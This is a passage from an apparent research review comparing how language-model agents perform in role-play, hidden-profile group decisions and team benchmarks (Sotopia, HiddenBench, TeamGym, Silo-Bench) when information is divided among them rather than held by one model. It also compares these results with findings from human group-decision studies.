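Using GPT-4 to judge the goal score is defensible. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues found that its goal scores had a correlation of 0.71 with human ratings for characters played by models. When they disagreed, GPT-4 usually gave the higher score. This difference would not affect the gap between modes if it were the same for all dialogue, but it would exaggerate the gap if it were larger for smooth, well-written dialogue.

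There is some evidence of the second problem. *Resonant Minds* (Shangguan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison of scripts and separate agents with GPT-4o on Sotopia's 90 scenarios, using 50 new characters. A model judge gave scripts 8.87 for achieving goals and separate agents 6.54, a larger gap than in 2024. Twenty-two people also rated goal achievement in dialogues from three of the scenarios, on a scale from 1 to 5, and gave scripts and separate agents almost the same score (3.82 and 3.76). They preferred the scripts overall, by 40.5% to 23.5%, so they did notice a difference in quality.

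That makes the mutual-friend result the best evidence in the original study. Readers can check whether two characters have found Jacob without judging how well the conversation went.

Shangguan and colleagues also tried to give separate agents some theory of mind. Before each reply, the agent writes down what its partner seems to believe, want, intend and feel, then drafts several answers. GPT-4o grades each draft for empathy, consistency and usefulness to the agent's goal, and the system sends the best one. The judge's goal score rose from 6.54 to 7.92, more than halfway to the scripts' score, although the partner's goals stayed hidden. But choosing among several drafts could raise the score even if the notes about the partner didn't help.

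GPT-3.5, Mixtral and GPT-4o (released in 2024) were already old when this rerun appeared. No one appears to have published results for all three modes with a leading model from 2026. Larger tests with newer models mostly divide documents and data among a team, so they provide little evidence about role-play.

High Sotopia scores for newer models don't show that the gap between performance with and without the partner's information has closed, either. In *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026), GPT-4o averages 9.12 for achieving goals and GPT-6 Astra 9.75, which leaves almost no room at the top of the scale. The same thirteen models differ more widely when they are scored on the outcome of the interaction instead of by a judge. GPT-4o's score also varies a lot between studies with different tasks, characters and partners, from 6.54 in *Resonant Minds* to 8.19 in *Probabilistic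 Modeling of Intentions in Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (2025) and 9.12 here. The rise from 6.95 for GPT-3.5 in 2024 to 9.75 for GPT-6 Astra in 2026 is therefore not enough to show that the gap has closed. That would require scores with and without the partner's information from the same test.

*Probabilistic Modeling of Intentions* includes an agent that resembles a Mindreader, because it can see its partner's intentions. It scored slightly worse than an agent that could only estimate those intentions and kept updating its estimate. The gap was 0.6% on all the scenarios and 1.7% on the hardest. These differences are small, but they suggest that an agent with full information isn't automatically the best possible agent, because it still has to use what it sees.

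Human performance is another reference point, since people can't read each other's goals either. On 20 Sotopia tasks, GPT-4 averaged 4.85 out of 10 with a human partner, while people averaged 5.95 with GPT-4 and 6.15 with each other. GPT-4 could therefore have done better even with goals hidden. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4, because Zhou, Zhu and colleagues chose these tasks for being especially hard for it. But even two people together scored far below 10, and a score near 10 may not be a sensible target when goals conflict.

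### Simulated and human conversations

Researchers often simulate conversations to learn how people would behave, or to train other models. For these purposes, a high goal score can be a defect. Kamoi and colleagues found that people in real meetings misunderstand each other, repeat themselves, wander off topic and answer evasively. With ordinary prompts, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4 all wrote conversations with far less of this behavior.

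After fine-tuning on real conversations, GPT-4.1 had a collaborativeness score of 5.7 when it wrote one turn at a time, exactly the human figure. But a count of individual behaviours showed that it repeated itself much more than people do, so the matching score did not mean that it collaborated the way they do. In one product meeting, the participants do nothing but agree with each other for five turns in a row.

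Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Destination, Wrong Journey*, found something similar in simulated counselling. They compared 1,300 human peer-support chats with 1,200 dialogues that models wrote in a single pass and 190 between separate patient and counsellor agents. The person seeking help ended in a positive mood in 67.3% of the human chats, 60.8% of the single-pass dialogues and 19.5% of the dialogues between separate agents. In 43.7% of the last group, the patient's mood never changed between positive, neutral and negative.

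This looks like the pattern from Sotopia, where scripts succeed and separate agents get stuck. But Gong and colleagues also examined SimPsyDial, an older set of dialogues between a separate patient and counsellor, and 84.2% of those ended positively, well above the human rate. Its dialogues stop when either speaker says goodbye or offers encouragement, which favors a positive ending. The prompts and the rule for ending a conversation can evidently move the result in either direction.

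Gong and colleagues then measured whether the speakers respond to each other. They calculated how much the counsellor's emotion in one turn helps predict the patient's next state, given the patient's current state and how far the conversation has progressed. The counsellor's emotion supplied 0.019 bits of information in the human chats, which is small, but only 0.001 bits in GPT-4o's single-pass dialogues. All eight sets of fully synthetic dialogues, whether from one writer or several agents, scored significantly below the human chats. A single writer can decide in advance that the patient will feel better near the end, regardless of what the counsellor says.

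More explicit instructions helped with the overall course of the conversation but not with this. When Gong and colleagues told GPT-4o to make the speakers respond to each other, the figure rose only to 0.002 bits. They repeated the experiment with GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and each closed less than 15% of the gap to the human chats. The weakness therefore persists in 2026 models, at least when they write scripts and only the prompt is changed. But it is a weakness in imitating people, and a model that writes unconvincing dialogue between two invented people could still respond well to a real patient.

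### Reporting what each agent could see

Zhou and colleagues proposed that every simulation study say which mode it used, because readers often can't tell. Their example is Generative Agents, a well-known 2023 simulation of life in a small town. The paper didn't mention whether one model wrote both sides of a conversation between inhabitants. Zhou and colleagues had to read the code, and found that an early version worked much like their Script mode.

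They suggested a one-page "simulation card", based on the model cards that developers publish with new models. The card covers whether the simulation has one agent or several, what information the agents hide from each other, whether they run on prompts or fine-tuned models, and whether people take part. It also covers the intended use and the metrics that suit it. A script may be good enough to illustrate a scenario, but a study of how strangers come to trust each other needs characters who don't know each other's secrets.

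Some later work addresses this concern. The instructions for generating dialogues in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) say "Do not script the full dialogue in one pass", and have a simulated user reveal information over several turns. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026) goes further by specifying which facts each agent may share and which it must keep private. But separating the agents is not enough for a scientific simulation. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) argues that researchers mostly check whether characters stay in role and sound plausible, when such a simulation also needs them to make decisions the way people do.

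A useful card would also record what the agents believe about each other's information. In the Mindreaders mode, the prompt gives each agent its partner's goal but still states that the agent's own goal "is only visible to you". A seller who trusts this prompt knows the buyer's target price but thinks its own is secret. In a negotiation with full information, both sides would know that each can see the other's target. This difference may partly explain why seeing the other side's price didn't bring the Mindreaders up to the level of the scripts.

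## Group decisions in which each member holds different facts

When two role-played characters fail to agree on a price, it can be hard to tell whether either made a mistake. Mistakes are easier to identify when a group has a common goal and one correct answer, as in the evacuation problem. Since 1985, psychologists have tested people on problems like this one, called hidden profiles, in which the facts everyone shares point to the wrong answer. People usually fail them too.

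### Hidden profiles in human groups

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three fictional candidates for student body president. Each candidate's profile had 16 items, which a separate sample of students had rated as positive, neutral or negative. Candidate A had eight positive items, while B and C had four each. All three had four negative items.

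Some groups received complete profiles. In others, each student read all four of A's negative items but a different two of its eight positive ones. Each also read all of B's positive items but only one negative item, so B looked better to everyone. Together, the four students still had every item, and the instructions warned them that the others might have information they lacked.

Before talking, 67% of the students with complete profiles preferred A, compared with 25% of the students whose information favored B. Discussion widened the gap, and 83% of the 18 groups with complete profiles chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups with divided profiles. Among students whose information favored B, support for B rose from 61% to 75%.

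Stasser and Titus expected groups to exchange more facts if their members disagreed at the start. In a second version of the divided condition, they therefore gave half of each group information that favored B and the other half information that favored C. Only 12% of those groups chose A. Across both versions, seven groups chose A, and all seven happened to include at least two members who already preferred A.

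A third of the students with complete profiles initially preferred someone else, so "best" may be a matter of taste here. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes addressed this in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* by giving each characteristic a fixed rating and paying people for the optimal choice. Their groups still found the best candidate less often than they would have by guessing.

A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, it found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when everyone had all the information. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports two correlations from the same meta-analysis. Decision quality had a correlation of 0.56 with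 how much of the private information a group pooled, and 0.25 with how far the discussion concentrated on private information. Squaring these correlations shows that the two measures account for about 31% and 6% of the variation in decision quality.

The number of private facts that members mention therefore seems to matter more than how long the group discusses them. A correlation can't show that pooling causes better decisions, since more capable groups may both pool more facts and decide better. But Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found a similar pattern when groups of three worked out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about shared facts, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected decision quality.

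### Why groups discuss what everyone already knows

Part of the explanation is probability, which makes shared facts dominate the conversation even if nobody prefers them. Suppose each of four people has an independent 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know. A fact that only one of them knows then has a 30% chance of coming up. A fact that all four know has a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴), because it comes up unless all of them leave it out.

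Stasser and Titus argue that people more easily recall facts that support their current choice, and feel that others expect them to argue for it. In a hidden profile, most members start with the wrong choice. In their memory tests, students with divided information recalled more of the winning candidate's good points after the discussion than before it, although most of them had read those points at the start. Their recall of the winner's bad points, which they could have learned from each other, did not improve significantly.

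Whether a group discusses facts or preferences first also affects how well it decides. In one experiment that Nicholson and colleagues describe, 40% of groups solved the problem when they exchanged facts before preferences, compared with 7% when they began with preferences.

People can also choose wrongly after seeing all the facts. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave each participant some of the facts, then the record of a discussion that contained all of them. Hardly any participants solved the problem, apparently because they judged the new facts in light of the choice they had already made. GPT-4.1 agents seem less prone to this, since they nearly always choose correctly once a rule requires them to share every fact. People and language models may therefore fail at the same task for partly different reasons.

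### What each private fact adds in the evacuation problem

The private facts in the evacuation problem come in pairs, and a group needs both facts in a pair to rule anything out. The table shows what a group could conclude after pooling different private facts.

| Private facts pooled | Ruled out | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|
| None, or one from each pair | Nothing for certain | West City or East Town |
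| River and dam | West City | East Town |
| Truck and fire | East Town | West City |
| All four | West City and East Town | North Hill |

North Hill, whose driveway is still open, becomes the clear choice only once the group knows that neither town can be reached. A group that shares half its private facts can therefore move from one wrong answer to another.

This makes the task less forgiving than choosing a student president, where each additional good point about A makes A look a little better. The same is true of most of HiddenBench. GPT-4.1 wrote the candidate tasks under instructions to give each agent one private fact and make every private fact necessary, so a group that leaves out one fact can get the answer wrong.

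### Results for 15 models

Li and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta on all 65 tasks, with ten sessions per task for each model. Averaged over the models, 30.1% of agents chose correctly after a group discussion, compared with 80.7% of single agents that had all the facts.

Scores varied widely between models. Gemini-2.5-Pro did best, scoring 67.1% after discussion and 98.1% when given all the facts. After discussion, Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 55.0% and the smaller Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite 39.4%. Discussion didn't help GPT-5-Nano at all. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning had the largest gap between the two scores, 75.0 points, so it was very bad at collecting the facts through discussion even though it used them well when it had them.

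The transcripts suggest a reason for these differences. Agents running on the best models noticed when a fact was new ("Your point about the dam is new to me") and asked what else the others knew, while agents running on weaker models agreed too early ("I agree—let's choose East Town"). These examples don't show how often each behavior occurred.

Later data suggest that Li and colleagues go too far in concluding that neither a model's size nor its accuracy with all the facts reliably predicts how well a group of its copies will do. In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) ran HiddenBench with ordinary discussion on 15 open-weight models, as a comparison for their method of steering group discussions. Across those models, accuracy with all the facts and accuracy after discussion had a correlation of 0.78.

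Some of that correlation comes from very small models that do badly at everything. Among the ten models that score at least 75% with all the facts, the correlation is 0.68 when each agent's vote is scored and 0.51 when the group's decision is scored. Individual skill is therefore at best a rough predictor of performance after discussion. For example, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B both score about 88% with all the facts, but after discussion one scores 46.0% and the other 29.0%.

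The newest models in that study are two versions of DeepSeek-V4, from 2026. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 47.4% after discussion and 93.3% with all the facts, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 39.5% and 88.1%. Both score above the average for Li and colleagues' models but well below Gemini-2.5-Pro, which is a year older. There seem to be no published HiddenBench scores for the leading closed models of late 2026, so it is unclear whether they still have such a large gap between the two conditions.

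### People and GPT-4.1 on the same tasks

Li and colleagues also gave three of the tasks to 24 groups of four people recruited online. Each group chatted for 15 minutes. Members earned $1 for a correct answer and another $1 if the whole group was right.

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts | Share of gap closed by discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% | 54% |
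| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% | 31% |

GPT-4.1 was better than people at drawing the right conclusion when it had all the facts, but worse at gathering them through conversation. If poor reasoning were the main problem, one would expect GPT-4.1 groups to beat the human groups.

The difference between people and GPT-4.1 may be partly due to their initial choices. One in eight people chose correctly before discussion, so some groups had a member who could argue for the right answer. Almost none of the GPT-4.1 groups had such a member, because four copies of one model that read nearly the same facts tend to make the same mistake. Initial support for the right answer also mattered in the 1985 experiment, where no group with divided profiles chose that answer, A, without it.

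The comparison is also small and not quite even. It covers only three tasks, and the agents worked under a limit on message length.

The participants who had all the facts voted before any discussion, so their score isn't a true ceiling either. In the 1985 experiment, discussion raised support for A from 67% to 85% among students who had complete profiles from the start. If fully informed people or agents had talked before voting here, the gaps might have been larger.

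### Longer discussions and larger groups

If agents fail because they run out of time, longer discussions should help. Li and colleagues varied the number of rounds for GPT-4.1 on the three tasks. For comparison, the last column gives the chance that agents in the evacuation problem would reveal all four private facts if each agent stated one of its eight facts at random in every round.

| Rounds | GPT-4.1 after discussion | Chance that random statements reveal all four private facts |
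|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.8% | 6% |
| 10 | 20.0% | 29% |
| 15 | 23.3% | 56% |
| 20 | 13.3% | 75% |

With 15 or 20 rounds, agents who spoke at random would reveal everything more than half the time. GPT-4.1 agents had enough turns but apparently used them to repeat shared facts or confirm a choice they had already made. Li and colleagues interpret the fall at 20 rounds as a sign that long discussions reinforce a wrong consensus. They may be right, but the fall is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so it could easily be chance. The data support the weaker claim that longer discussions did not solve the problem.

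HiddenBench has seven tasks for groups of three agents and 58 for groups of four. To test larger groups, researchers generated and checked five new tasks for each size.

| Agents | Tasks | Before discussion | After discussion | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 16.7% | 51.4% | 34.8 |
| 4 | 58 | 7.2% | 32.1% | 25.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 11.6% | 18.0% | 6.4 |
| 6 | 5 | 8.7% | 28.3% | 19.7 |
| 7 | 5 | 1.7% | 2.3% | 0.6 |

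Larger groups did worse overall, but the decline wasn't steady. Groups of six gained three times as much as groups of five. Each group size had only five tasks, so a single task going from never solved to always solved would raise that size's average by 20 points. The choice of tasks could therefore account for much of the pattern.

We would also expect a decline even if agents communicated equally well in groups of any size. When each agent has one private fact and the answer needs all of them, a larger group has more facts to collect. If every private fact has an 80% chance of being shared, a group of three collects all of them 51% of the time and a group of seven 21% of the time. The seven-agent groups did much worse than 21%, so something else probably went wrong, or their five tasks were unusually hard.

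*Interpersonal heart rate synchrony* notes that when human groups grow from three to eight members, they typically have longer discussions with a greater proportion of shared information, but don't necessarily bring up more private information or make better decisions.

GPT-4.1's score varies widely between sets of tasks even when the group size stays at four. Its agents scored 23.3% on the three tasks that Li and colleagues also gave to people, 32.1% on all 58 four-agent tasks, and 3.7% on a set of 18 used for later experiments. Those 18 include the first three, which at 23.3% would bring the average to 3.9% even if the agents scored zero on the other 15. The researchers picked those 15 at random from the benchmark, so near-zero scores on all of them would be surprising. The experiments probably differ in set-up or scoring, which makes comparisons between them unsafe.

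### How large the gap would be on other tasks

HiddenBench shows that groups of language models can fail badly even when their members together have enough information to succeed. It is much less useful for predicting how often this will happen in ordinary work, partly because of the filter on its tasks and at least as much because of how the tasks divide the facts.

Stasser and Titus give an example in which three people choose between options A and B. Seven facts support A and four support B, all equally convincing, and the facts can be divided among the three people in several ways.

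| Division of the facts | What each member sees | Choice before talking |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees everything | 7 for A, 4 for B | A |
| Both kinds spread evenly | 3 for A, 2 for B | A |
| Some facts for A are private | 5 for A, 4 for B | A |
| Most facts for A are private | 3 for A, 4 for B | B |

Only the last division is a hidden profile. In the second and third, members lack many of the facts, but they can vote without exchanging any and still choose A. A benchmark made of such tasks would show almost no gap, even for agents that share nothing. Nobody seems to have measured how often real group decisions are hidden profiles. Tasks that need an exact figure from every member are different, because one missing figure makes the answer wrong however the other facts are divided.

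Agents in HiddenBench also get no hint that the others hold different facts, which many real agents would have. Li and colleagues motivate their work with three agents who diagnose a system failure, one from network logs, one from hardware sensors and one from software exceptions. Those roles would give each agent good reason to think that the others see different data. The agents in the evacuation problem have no such clue. *CollabSim* (2026), a set of multi-agent experiments that includes a hidden profile, gives the hint directly: "Other participants may possess information that is unavailable to you."

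The missing hint probably explains part of the gap, but not all. GPT-4.1 agents did better when Li and colleagues told them that their facts differed, but they still scored far below what they achieved with full information. The students in 1985 were given a similar warning and still mostly chose the wrong candidate.

On some tasks, groups with divided information can do better after discussion than agents who have all the facts but do not talk. Babu and colleagues generated a second benchmark about planning trips for groups of travelers and tested 12 models on it. On average, groups with divided information made the right choice 25.4% of the time before discussion and 49.8% after it, compared with 36.6% for agents who had all the facts but did not talk. For Llama-3.3-70B, the scores were 72.8% after discussion and 52.0% with all the facts but no discussion.

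Babu and colleagues suggest that models overlook relevant facts when they receive them all at once, and that a conversation brings those facts out gradually. The groups also did more computation, since they exchanged messages before voting and the fully informed agents did not. Finding out whether dividing the information helped or hurt on these tasks would require letting the fully informed agents talk as well.

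## Documents and data divided among a team

Most workplace information is less misleading than the facts in a hidden profile. It is spread through long documents or tables of numbers, and answering a question requires finding the relevant pieces and combining them. Three benchmarks from 2026 divide such material among agents and compare the team with a single model that has all of it.

### Finding the facts that a decision needs

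One problem in *TeamGym* concerns the 2022 accounts of CVS Health, an American pharmacy and insurance company. The task is to calculate the number of digital customers per $1 billion of revenue in three business segments and identify the segment with the highest ratio. The answer depends on four facts: CVS had 47 million digital customers, and its revenue was $91.4 billion from health care benefits, $169.2 billion from pharmacy services and $106.6 billion from retail. The ratios are 0.51, 0.28 and 0.44 million customers per $1 billion, so health care benefits has the highest. Calculating any of the ratios requires the customer count, and comparing all three segments requires every revenue figure.

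Park and colleagues find such sets of facts as follows:

1. They take questions from an existing collection, along with the correct answer and the reasoning behind it. If the collection doesn't include the reasoning, a model that knows the answer writes it.
2. They use the reasoning and any expert annotations to pick out candidate passages, such as sentences, paragraphs or blocks of code.
3. A model has to reach the correct answer from all the candidates together.
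4. They remove one candidate at a time and ask whether the answer is now in doubt. If it is, they put the candidate back. If not, they discard it.
5. They stop when every remaining passage is necessary.

The formal definition uses Ω(S), the set of all possible cases that fit the facts in S. For CVS, if S leaves out retail revenue, Ω(S) includes cases with every plausible retail figure. S is sufficient if at least one decision is the best one in every case in Ω(S), and minimal if removing any single fact makes it insufficient. Nobody can list all the cases, so in practice a model judges whether S is sufficient and minimal. Its judgement seems fairly reliable. When Park and colleagues had a different model check 134 removals from two of the collections, it agreed in 129 of them that the missing fact was necessary.

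Software repair needs a looser definition of sufficiency because many different patches can fix the same fault. For repair tasks, a set of facts is sufficient if a model can use it to write a patch that passes hidden tests within five rounds of editing.

The evaluation uses 341 problems from 12 source collections, under three conditions:

- One model receives all the necessary facts and decides.
- Each participant receives one fact. A coordinator questions one participant at a time, gets 15 replies in total, and decides.
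- Each participant receives source material that contains its fact, and the coordinator works as before. In the legal problems, a participant has to find a fact of about 100 tokens in about 9,600 tokens of text.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved the CVS problem in all three conditions. The company's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it only when one model had all four facts. When the facts were divided, the coordinator asked 15 questions and every reply was empty. When the team worked from source material, one participant assigned the $169.2 billion to the wrong segment, and the coordinator eventually gave up.

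### Losses by subject and by model

Averaged over the eight models and 12 collections, success was 63.4% with all the facts in one place. It fell 22.9 points to 40.5% with the facts divided, and another 19.9 points to 20.6% when participants had to find them. The table breaks these averages down by subject, giving each collection equal weight.

| Subject | One model with all the facts | Facts divided | Facts to be found in documents |
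|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 75% | 50% | 30% |
| Finance | 61% | 36% | 20% |
| Medicine | 64% | 38% | 10% |
| Software | 29% | 19% | 5% |

The drops are smallest in software only because performance there was already poor. Even with all the facts, seven of the eight models never completed a software repair.

Results also vary widely within a subject. Dividing the facts lowered teams' success rate from 90.4% to 72.5% on commercial contracts and from 88.9% to 47.9% on banking regulations. The contract problems typically need two facts and the banking problems about six, which may explain much of the difference. If each fact had a 90% chance of being communicated, a team would keep 81% of its successes with two facts and 53% with six. The actual figures are 80% and 54%. The close match is partly luck, though, because a collection of Chinese enforcement cases also needs six facts per problem, and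 teams kept 79% of their successes there.

The appendix results also show whether stronger models lose less. The next table averages them over the 12 collections.

| Model | One model with all the facts | Facts divided | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94% | 78% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 47% | 42% |
| Qwen3-235B | 76% | 49% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73% | 44% | 40% |
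| Qwen3-32B | 61% | 38% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53% | 33% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 49% | 27% | 44% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 21% | 8% | 62% |

GPT-5.5, the strongest model, loses much the smallest share, and the weakest loses the largest. The six in between show no clear trend. (In percentage points, Gemma 3 4B loses slightly less than GPT-5.5, which is a good example of why point gaps flatter weak models.)

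GPT-5.5's losses from divided facts are concentrated in a few subjects. Dividing the facts barely lowered its score on tax calculations (93.3% to 91.1%) and made no difference on checking claims against financial filings (86.7% both ways). But its score fell from 96.6% to 65.5% on medical records, from 84.4% to 43.8% on questions about code, and from 72.2% to 19.4% on software repair. A "fact" in the repair tasks averages about 3,600 tokens of code and program output, which is hard to pass on in a message. Length can't explain the drop on questions about code, where facts average only 130 tokens.

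The best model tested has nearly overcome the problem of divided information in tax and finance, when participants already have the facts. These results suggest that divided information is not a fixed obstacle for language models, but they give no reason to expect the same progress everywhere.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's large loss is partly due to formatting. Replies must follow a set format, and a run counts as a failure if the test's software can't read one. In the legal problems, the two Claude models caused 254 of the 280 formatting failures, and on merger agreements Sonnet fell from 96.7% to 3.3%. Leaving out all unreadable runs reduces the legal gap from 25.5 points to 20.5, so formatting accounts for about a fifth of it. Park and colleagues kept only the first 500 characters of each failed reply, so they can't tell whether the models ignored the format or ran out of space.

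### Who holds the facts and who speaks

Participants in *TeamGym* have short public descriptions, such as "release-condition reviewer", that hint at what each one knows. The agents in the evacuation problem had no such hints. When Park and colleagues shuffled the descriptions in 29 problems about lawsuits, so that each one belonged to the wrong participant, the average score from a model judge fell by 30.7 points. Every necessary fact came up in all 29 discussions with the correct descriptions, compared with 18 after the shuffle.

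All the results above come from teams in which a coordinator chooses whom to question. Park and colleagues also tried four other arrangements, including one where participants speak in a fixed order and one where they all answer at once. The best arrangement depends on how the facts are divided.

One experiment compared teams that had a coordinator with teams that spoke in a fixed order. It used 59 finance problems and two Qwen3 models, and the participants had source material. When each participant held one fact, teams succeeded 62.7% of the time with a coordinator and 80.5% with a fixed order. When one participant held all the facts but one, the success rates fell to 36.4% and 67.8%, so the gap grew from 17.8 to 31.4 percentage points.

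The coordinator almost always questioned the right participants, but its questions were too narrow. In one problem, it asked a participant about the fees a company had earned from financial restructuring. The participant also held facts about an acquisition, taxes and staff pay, but left most of them out. A narrow question does little harm when the participant has only one fact to give.

To test this explanation, Park and colleagues kept the same order of speakers but replaced each of the coordinator's questions with "It is your turn to contribute." The success rate rose from 37.3% to 64.1% with concentrated facts, but only from 65.5% to 71.5% with one fact per agent.

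Letting everyone speak can lower a team's success when some participants have nothing useful to say. In one set of tax problems, two participants held all the necessary facts and everyone answered at once. Giving source documents to the other participants lowered success from 69.7% to 22.5%, mainly because their messages misled or distracted the model making the final decision. The legal results also depended on whether everyone had relevant facts. Teams in which each speaker chose the next one did 3.9 points better than teams that answered all at once when everybody shared one of the facts, but 9.8 points worse when the team included an extra participant without any.

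Across 11 of the collections, changing who held the facts altered an arrangement's advantage or disadvantage against the coordinator by at most 6.5 points on average, a real effect but much smaller than the 22.9-point gap. The finance results show that a different arrangement can recover a good part of what a team loses, so 22.9 points is the loss from dividing facts under one particular way of running the team.

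### When the data grow with the team

Another reason to use a team is that the data may be too much for one model. *Silo-Bench* tests this with 30 algorithmic tasks, ten at each of three levels of communication. Finding the largest number is at the lowest level, computing running totals is in the middle, and sorting is at the top.

Teams of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 agents communicate by direct message, broadcast or shared files, for up to 100 rounds. Combining these team sizes and communication methods with three models gives 54 set-ups, tested in 1,620 runs. DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 36.9%, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B 16.9%, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B 8.2%. All three are open-weight models from 2025, so these results are weak evidence of how the best models of late 2026 would perform.

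Officially, a run succeeds only if every agent submits the right answer. In one run, 97 of 100 agents agreed on a count and the team still failed. But the published averages seem to follow a more lenient rule. Each combination of task and communication method had one run at each of the six team sizes, so all-or-nothing scores could only average 0, 17, 33, 50, 67, 83 or 100%. DeepSeek-V3.1's results include 99%, 52% and 2%. The averages are probably the share of agents that answered correctly. If so, the unanimity requirement doesn't lower the averages for large teams.

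*Silo-Bench* compares the team with a single model that has all of the team's data. The relative coordination cost is the share of the single model's successes that the team loses. The table shows the results for the top level.

| Team size | One model with all the data | Team | Gap in points | Relative coordination cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.0% | 41.0% | 39.0 | 49% |
| 10 | 60.0% | 9.0% | 51.0 | 85% |
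| 50 | 26.7% | 0% | 26.7 | 100% |
| 100 | 10.0% | 0% | 10.0 | 100% |

The problem grows with the team, so the single model also does worse. The gap in points therefore shrinks between 10 and 100 agents, even though the teams no longer succeed at all.

The exact losses are doubtful for small teams. The table's source attributes these results to GPT-OSS-120B and lists an average success rate of 62% for pairs of agents over the three levels, but the paper's main results list only 34% for pairs running on that model. With the lower figure, the average loss for a pair would be 61% instead of 31%. The two sets of results are closer for teams of 50 (8% and 5%), so the conclusion that large teams lose most of the single model's success is more reliable.

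In these results the single model always beats the team, even on the largest inputs, where dividing the data should help most. That may not be true of every model. Teams of 100 DeepSeek-V3.1 agents averaged 40.6% on the lowest level, twice the 20.0% baseline listed for GPT-OSS-120B. The paper's tables include no baseline for DeepSeek, so they don't show whether it gained from the division.

Tasks that require the same communication can also differ greatly in difficulty. At the lowest level, DeepSeek-V3.1's agents scored 100% on counting votes and 6.1% on a checksum, which combines numbers bit by bit. Both tasks need one partial result from each agent, so the calculation must cause much of the failure on the checksum. This fits the paper's conclusion that agents often exchange enough information but combine it badly.

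### Planning a menu from numbers or from descriptions

In *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) give agents a joint decision with many possible answers of different quality. Their benchmark has 180 problems, 60 in each of three types. In the first type, two agents plan a menu for two guests. Each agent knows the quantities of about half the ingredients and one guest's score for every dish.

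Let xⱼ be 1 if dish j is on the menu and 0 if it isn't, and let cⱼ be the total of both guests' scores for dish j. The agents should choose the menu that maximizes c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … without using more of any ingredient than they have. A standard solver can find the best menu from the full information, and the agents' score is the value of their menu as a percentage of the best menu's value. A menu that exceeds the supply of any ingredient scores zero.

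The second type replaces the guests' scores with descriptions of their habits, allergies and health goals, and each agent sees only some of this information. One agent sees a guest's allergies 70% of the time and the other sees them 80% of the time, so if the draws are independent, neither sees them 6% of the time. Some loss is therefore unavoidable, even for a model that receives both agents' information.

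GPT-5.1 did almost as well in a pair as alone when it had numbers, but not when it had descriptions. Neither condition in the table allowed mathematical tools.

| GPT-5.1 | Two agents | One model with all the information |
|---|---|---|
| Menus from numerical scores | 95.6 | 96.7 |
| Menus from verbal descriptions | 56.0 | 90.7 |
| Verbal descriptions, with partial credit for impossible menus | 79.9 | 90.7 |

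The data suggest that the loss comes almost entirely from menus that needed too many ingredients, not from a failure to understand or describe the guests. Only 60% of the pairs' menus were possible with the ingredients available, and those menus must have averaged about 93 (56.0 divided by 0.60), slightly above the single model's score. The agents exceeded the ingredient limits even though they received the quantities as numbers in both versions.

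GPT-5.1's agents overestimated 47% of the ingredient quantities in the verbal version, compared with 36% in the numerical one. Their messages were limited in length, so discussing the guests may have left less room for the stock list. DeepSeek-V3.2's pairs didn't have the same problem. In the verbal version, 93% of their menus were possible and they scored 78.5, compared with 92.5 for the single model.

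### Teams that beat a single model

In the third type of problem, three agents divide ten tasks among themselves. Each agent has private limits, such as its available time, and sees only part of a shared budget. The agents talk for up to six rounds, and one of them, the leader, makes the final decision.

Here several models did better as a team with the information divided among its members than as a single model with all of it. Without tools, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. With a solver and a calculator, three of the smaller models did clearly better as teams. GPT-4.1-mini scored 68.0 as a team and 44.8 alone, Qwen3-30B scored 60.0 and 36.2, and Qwen3-32B scored 47.3 and 28.2.

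Wang and colleagues' explanation is that discussion gives agents a chance to catch mistakes. In one example, a single model worked out that a plan would take an agent seven hours when only six were available, then submitted the plan anyway. When separate agents discussed the same problem, they rejected a plan that exceeded their own limits.

To test the explanation, Wang and colleagues gave all three agents the complete information and still let them talk. This is the comparison that was missing for the trip-planning groups, where divided groups beat informed agents who didn't talk. The results with tools are:

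| Model | Divided information, with discussion | Full information, no discussion | Full information, with discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 76.1 | 93.4 | 99.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80.6 | 89.3 | 93.9 |
| GLM-4.7 | 64.4 | 63.4 | 81.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 68.0 | 44.8 | 96.3 |

When every team member had all the information, discussion raised GPT-4.1-mini's score by 51.5 points. Dividing the information among the members lowered the score by 28.3 points, so the team still beat the single model by 23.2 points.

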